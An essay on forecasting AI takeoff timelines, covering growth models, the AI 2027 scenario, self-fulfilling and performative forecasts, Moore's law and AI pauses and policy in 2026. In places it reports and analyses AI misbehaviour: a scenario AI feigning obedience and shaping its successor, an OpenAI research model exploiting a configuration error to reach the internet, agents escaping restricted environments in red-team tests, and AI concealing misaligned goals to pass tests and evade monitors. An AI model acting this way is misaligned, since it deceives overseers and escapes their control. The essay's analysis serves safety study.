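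The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes closer to representing intelligence. Once AI can do all the coding, progress in the model depends mainly on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI with better taste makes more progress with the same computing power. The fastest takeoffs usually occur when taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The model represents this skill but leaves out the AI's goals, so it can forecast how capable the AI becomes but not what the AI does with its capabilities.

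Leaving out goals can also distort a forecast of the pace. Yudkowsky remarks that an intelligent agent will look for a way round whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks don't try to push a neutron-absorbing rod back out. Eli Lifland, another AI Futures forecaster, makes a small adjustment of this kind. He shortens his takeoff forecast partly because he expects AI companies with huge amounts of AI labour to switch to research that needs less computing power.

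An AI system's goals can also slow progress. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasting work in 2026, thinks companies might have trouble fully automating coding because their AI systems aren't honest or reliable enough, however skilled they are. A company can't leave its research to a system that may be pursuing a different goal. Measurements of the speedup already reflect some of this problem, but it could get worse as people check less of the work.

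### Scenarios that reason from motives

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, does represent goals, and it predicts events from what a company, governments and AI systems would do to achieve theirs. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain races to automate its own research, and each of its AI systems is more capable and harder to supervise than the last. One of them, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with its developers' but pretends to be obedient, and it tries to shape its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals.

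This kind of forecast covers outcomes that a growth model can't, but it depends on the premises behind the airport argument. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario, discusses three questions that knowing r would not help answer: what the AI will want, whether it can give its successors the same goals, and whether there will be only one such AI.

The group has since graded the scenario, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts AI progress at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the story, depending on which measures the graders use and how they combine them. They judged the section on early 2026, about coding automation, to be very accurate. In the scenario, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind, while the ECI suggests a gap of around four months.

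The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. It described the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing getting more computing power, but the graders saw no sign of this. They also doubted that the leading companies had reached the level of security in the story, since the companies weren't yet secure against current AI agents. The largest error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey the graders had chosen showed no increase, although they now wonder whether it was the right measure.

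These misses are mostly about what governments, companies and the public would decide or notice, while the better predictions are mostly about the pace of the technology. That fits the view that trends are easier to forecast than choices, at least over a year or two. But the evidence is weak, because the group graded its own work, there are only a few predictions of each kind, and the story's main claims about what AI systems want are about more capable systems than the group could check. The Chinese government may also want to win the race as much as the scenario supposed, but not yet believe that the race is so close.

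### The spread of current forecasts

A forecaster's choice of model can change a forecast more than a year of new data does. When the AI Futures group replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model*, its median date for full coding automation moved about three to five years later, mostly because the new model assumed smaller speedups from AI before that point. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

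In August, Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods gave him nearly the same date. One used the speedup in coding, another the revenue of AI companies, and the third METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters concede that they might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

The takeoff itself is harder to forecast than its start. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of an automated coder and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years, which leaves 30% for a gap of one to three years and 40% for longer or never. His uncertainty across these three outcomes is 1.57 bits, and giving them equal probabilities would make it 1.58. He clearly wasn't claiming to know the pace, although the number of bits depends on how the periods are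 divided. Kokotajlo likewise said that he trusted the model less about takeoff speeds than about when coding automation would arrive.

The August update lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because the group's model now includes the time needed to retrain an AI with each new set of algorithms. Halstead made a similar change by hand. In a quarter of his simulations, he doesn't allow a takeoff shorter than six months, in case AI research has other steps that must happen one after another. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

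Forecasters outside the group have answered different questions, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Someone could accept both the superforecasters' number and Clark's if they thought an AI able to build its successor would still have to wait for chips.

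## When the agents can read the forecast and choose the pace

AI companies and governments read forecasts about AI, and may speed up, slow down or pass laws because of them. By contrast, the bacteria in Lenski's flasks didn't evolve any differently after his group published a curve predicting their fitness. When people react to a forecast, they can cause what it predicts, as when a newspaper's false report that a bank is about to fail starts the run that ruins it. They can also prevent it, as when a radio warning about a traffic jam keeps so many drivers at home that the jam never forms.

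### Can a public forecast come true?

It might seem that nobody could ever publish a correct forecast about people who will react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this doesn't follow. As Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains, they considered a published forecast P of a price and described the price that results as

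p = R(P)

where R stands for how the market reacts. The forecast comes true if R(P) = P. They proved that at least one such forecast exists if R is continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump) and bounded (the result stays within fixed limits). Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls in the same year.

The proof is simple when the forecast is a single number. Suppose superintelligence will arrive between 0 and 60 months from now, whatever anyone publishes. A forecast of 0 months can't be too late, and a forecast of 60 can't be too early. If the arrival date changes gradually as we raise the forecast from 0 to 60, the two must be equal at some point. That forecast is self-consistent, meaning it still comes true after people have heard it and reacted.

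Let f be the published forecast in months. Suppose early dates alarm people into slowing development, so that arrival comes in 48 − 0.5f months. Then a forecast of 20 months leads to arrival in 38. Solving f = 48 − 0.5f gives f = 32, the only forecast that comes true. If early dates make companies race instead, arrival might come in 12 + 0.5f months, and only a forecast of 24 months comes true.

Now suppose that any forecast under 30 months triggers a ban that delays arrival to 60 months, while any other forecast leaves arrival at 20 months. No forecast comes true, because the arrival time jumps from 60 months to 20 when the forecast reaches 30.

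| Published forecast | Arrival if warnings cause delay | Arrival if forecasts cause racing | Arrival if early forecasts trigger a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| 24 months | 36 | **24** | 60 |
| 32 months | **32** | 28 | 20 |
| 40 months | 28 | 32 | 20 |

Even with the ban, a forecaster who knew everything about how the government behaves could correctly predict 20 months, but only if she kept the forecast to herself, because telling anyone would change the outcome.

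Publishing a probability helps only if the reaction to it is gradual. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability q that superintelligence will arrive within 30 months, and the chance of a ban is also q. If superintelligence will arrive in that time unless it is banned, the true probability is 1 − q. The forecast matches the true probability only when q is 50%, which leaves a full bit of uncertainty, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

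More than one forecast can also be self-consistent. Suppose companies race whenever the forecast is under 30 months, and arrival takes 20 months if they race and 50 if they don't. A forecast of either 20 or 50 months would then come true if companies believed it, so a forecaster whom everyone believed would help determine the date by choosing which one to publish.

### Knowing how people will react

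To find a self-consistent forecast, a forecaster has to know R, including how many people will believe her. Palacio-Vera thinks this is so hard that a correct public forecast might exist without anyone finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

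In Palacio-Vera's own model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If enough people are hermits and everyone learns from past mistakes, a forecaster can make a correct public forecast whenever she could make a correct private one, even if she doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes her, her public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible. AI companies that hurry because they expect their rivals to hurry are trackers. But the model contains very many people, each with little effect on the outcome, while only a few companies lead in AI.

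Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem. If a bank predicts that a customer won't repay a loan and therefore charges him more interest, it makes his default more likely. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), use "performative" for predictions that change what they are predicting. They analyse what happens when someone fits a model, uses it, collects the new data that result and fits it again. The process settles down if people don't react too strongly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, gives the condition as

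ε < γ / β

where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ how sharply the penalty for errors curves, and β how sensitive the slope of that penalty is to changes in the model and the data. For a forecast of a single number with a penalty equal to the squared error, γ / β is 1. Changing the forecast by a month must therefore change the arrival date by less than a month.

The example in which warnings cause delay meets this condition. A forecaster who starts at 20 months and publishes each result as her next forecast gets 38, 29, 33.5 and 31.25, approaching 32. If people reacted three times as strongly, so that arrival was 80 − 1.5f, a forecast of 32 months would still come true, but a forecaster who started at 31 would get 33.5, 29.75 and 35.4, moving further away each time. With the ban, she would alternate between 20 and 60 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms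 in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that jumps in people's reactions are common in practice and can quickly make predictions unstable.

A model that has stopped changing isn't necessarily accurate either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which repeated refitting leads to the model with the largest average error once people have reacted to it. That model is the best one for the situation it has created, but another model would have created a situation that was easier to predict.

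A bank can refit its model every year, whereas a takeoff happens once. Forecasters can see whether an alarming forecast leads to more investment or more regulation, but they can't observe the arrival date and then make a new forecast, so they would have to work out the reaction to their forecast in advance.

Past data may be misleading here. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In older data, years of high inflation tended to have low unemployment, so it looked as if a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But if workers come to expect higher prices, they ask for higher wages, and the benefit disappears. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together. Some Keynesian economists thought this had other causes, and they tested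 whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour as much as Lucas supposed. His critique applies only to relations that depend on what people expect, so a new law might change how many chips a company buys, but not how much heat each chip gives off.

### Moore's law as a target

People's reactions to a forecast can also make a trend more regular. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmakers Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

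Moore designed his law partly to drive innovation and outcompete other chipmakers, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020). Intel couldn't keep to the law's schedule alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and later international roadmaps, which listed what chips should be able to do in future years.

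A company that made lenses for printing circuits could learn from a roadmap how fine the circuits would need to be several years later. If it finished early, chipmakers might not yet have the other equipment they needed to use its lenses, and if it finished late, it could lose its customers. Each company therefore had a reason to aim for the same date. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

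There are good reasons to doubt how much the target contributed. Mollick (2006) finds the reputation of Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy hard to reconcile with how the law performed. One problem is that people have used different versions of the law, so someone who chooses the version afterwards can easily find one that fits. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, doubling every 18 months (a popular compromise) by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

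The first national roadmap came in the early 1990s, more than 25 years after Moore's first prediction, so it can't explain the earlier progress. Nobody can compare the industry with an otherwise identical one that had no target. The industry kept up its pace while the research this required rose 18-fold, which seems significant because companies might not have spent so much without a shared schedule. But they also made a lot of money from better chips, which might explain the spending instead.

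The roadmaps were less reliable on details. Their forecasts of chip speed became much more pessimistic in 2007. *Looking to the Future* compares older roadmap predictions with the chips of 2016 and finds that the predictions slightly underestimated how much circuits would shrink, but missed several components that chipmakers had moved onto the processor. A shared goal can keep many companies on schedule only while it is physically possible, and the last edition of the international roadmap forecast that circuits would stop shrinking.

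### What companies and governments chose in 2026

AI companies had no shared schedule of this kind. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.

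On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

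President Trump rejected the idea within days, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. A forecaster who knew this goal could have predicted his refusal without knowing the words he would use.

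OpenAI did pause, but because of an incident. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, so for about three weeks an outsider relying on OpenAI's public statements could have thought that training was still on hold. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training, according to The Tribune.

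Anthropic's delay is a better example of a company reacting to a forecast, because Amodei says no incident caused it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

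Six weeks is short compared with the uncertainty in most takeoff forecasts, but US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose one company would reach superintelligence in 20 months and its closest rival in 21. If the leader delays by six weeks, superintelligence arrives only one month later, but the rival gets there first. So a short delay can change the outcome while barely affecting the pace, if the two companies would use superintelligence differently.

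Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see training begin. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October IPO filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The delay is therefore probably real, but the filing doesn't show how much it slowed progress. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which could matter more than the delay.

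It is also unclear how much companies lose by slowing down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's September pause as having "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. If companies lose little by pausing, forecasters should expect more pauses.

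No law followed in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to the president, who calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only big companies can afford. The companies did sign a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. They agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments limits how fast they develop AI.

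Congress might still do so. The Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is too early to say what form AI policy will take. A forecast of a slowdown based only on what the companies' leaders in September said they wanted would so far have been mostly wrong. This fits the employees' explanation that nobody wants to slow down alone, though eleven weeks is little time to pass a law.

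### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many forecasters avoid predicting such choices. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes a forecast easier to publish. In the example with the ban, any single date the forecaster publishes turns out wrong, but a forecast of "20 months without a ban, 60 with one" is correct whatever the government does.

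A reader who wants to know what will actually happen still has to estimate how likely each condition is. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance if governments impose strict limits. If she thinks limits have a 30% chance, the overall probability is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55

If she gives them a 60% chance, it is 0.40. Her forecast may affect whether governments impose limits, so she still has to account for people's reactions, but she has separated that problem from the question of what is technically possible.

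Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If governments do impose limits, nobody will find out what would have happened without them. A forecaster whose predicted date passes could also use the condition as an excuse, since companies have already slowed down a little. But the known pauses, one of 11 days and another of at least six weeks at a different company, are too short to explain an error of two years.

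Some proposed limits would make the pace easier to predict. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and says that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, except for safety work. If a takeoff needed ten handovers from one model to the next, the waits alone would total 20 to 30 months under the law and less than five months under Anthropic's rule. The law would let forecasters rule out the fastest takeoffs, provided it covered every company able to carry one out.

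But she would make the mistake Lucas described if she simply added 60 to 90 days to the usual time between models. A company that had to wait after each new model would have a reason to release fewer models and improve each one more. It might also keep improving its old model during the wait. The rule would probably still slow progress, but by less than this calculation suggests.

### Agents with a reason to be hard to predict

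In the examples so far, people reacted to forecasts but didn't care whether the forecaster was right. In a conflict they have reason to care, because an agent may lose if its opponent can predict what it will do. Suppose a smuggler takes one of two roads each night, and the police can watch only one of them. He can carry goods worth £3,000 on the main road, but only £1,000 on the mountain road. If the police catch him, he loses the goods and earns nothing. If he always takes the main road, the police will wait for him there every night.

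His best plan is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Each night he should take the main road with a probability of one in four, and otherwise the mountain road. If the police watch the main road, he has a three in four chance of earning £1,000, and if they watch the mountain road, he has a one in four chance of earning £3,000. Either way, he averages £750 a night. The police can't reduce this even if they know his probabilities, as long as they don't know which road he will take that night. Their best plan is to watch the main road three nights in four, which prevents him from averaging more than £750.

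A spectator with a fast enough computer could work out Deep Blue's next move. But if the smuggler chooses each night's road by tossing two coins, a forecaster who knows his plan, however intelligent or fast, is still left with about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about which road he'll take.

The smuggler's average income is still predictable. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every game with two players, a finite number of options and directly opposed interests has a definite average result when both play as well as possible. Over a thousand nights, the smuggler will earn close to £750,000. His income on a single night is much harder to predict. If two superintelligences fought only once for control of the world, there would be no long run to average over, and a forecaster who knew each side's exact chance of winning might still be unable to predict the winner.

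Agents sometimes gain by making their plans predictable. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window becomes completely predictable, so his opponent has to swerve to avoid a crash. Companies that want to slow down together also gain from being predictable to one another. OpenAI says that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It has therefore begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

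An AI system with a goal its developers would reject has a reason to hide that goal until they can no longer interfere. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI has a different goal from the intended one. If an AI with the intended goal always passes a test and an AI with a different goal fails it half the time, one pass lowers the 20% to 11%, and ten independent passes lower it to about 0.02%. If an AI with a different goal can hide it perfectly, it also passes every test, and the probability stays at 20% no matter how many tests the developers run.

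If the AI successfully concealed its goal, its behaviour would be easier to predict in the short run, because it would do what its developers wanted whichever goal it had. Its behaviour would become uncertain once it no longer needed their approval. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and proposes requiring companies to show they can still monitor a model before going past the first agreed capability threshold. The value of such a rule to a forecaster depends on whether the monitoring can detect an AI that is trying to avoid detection. If it can't, she should expect a perfect safety record from an AI with either goal.
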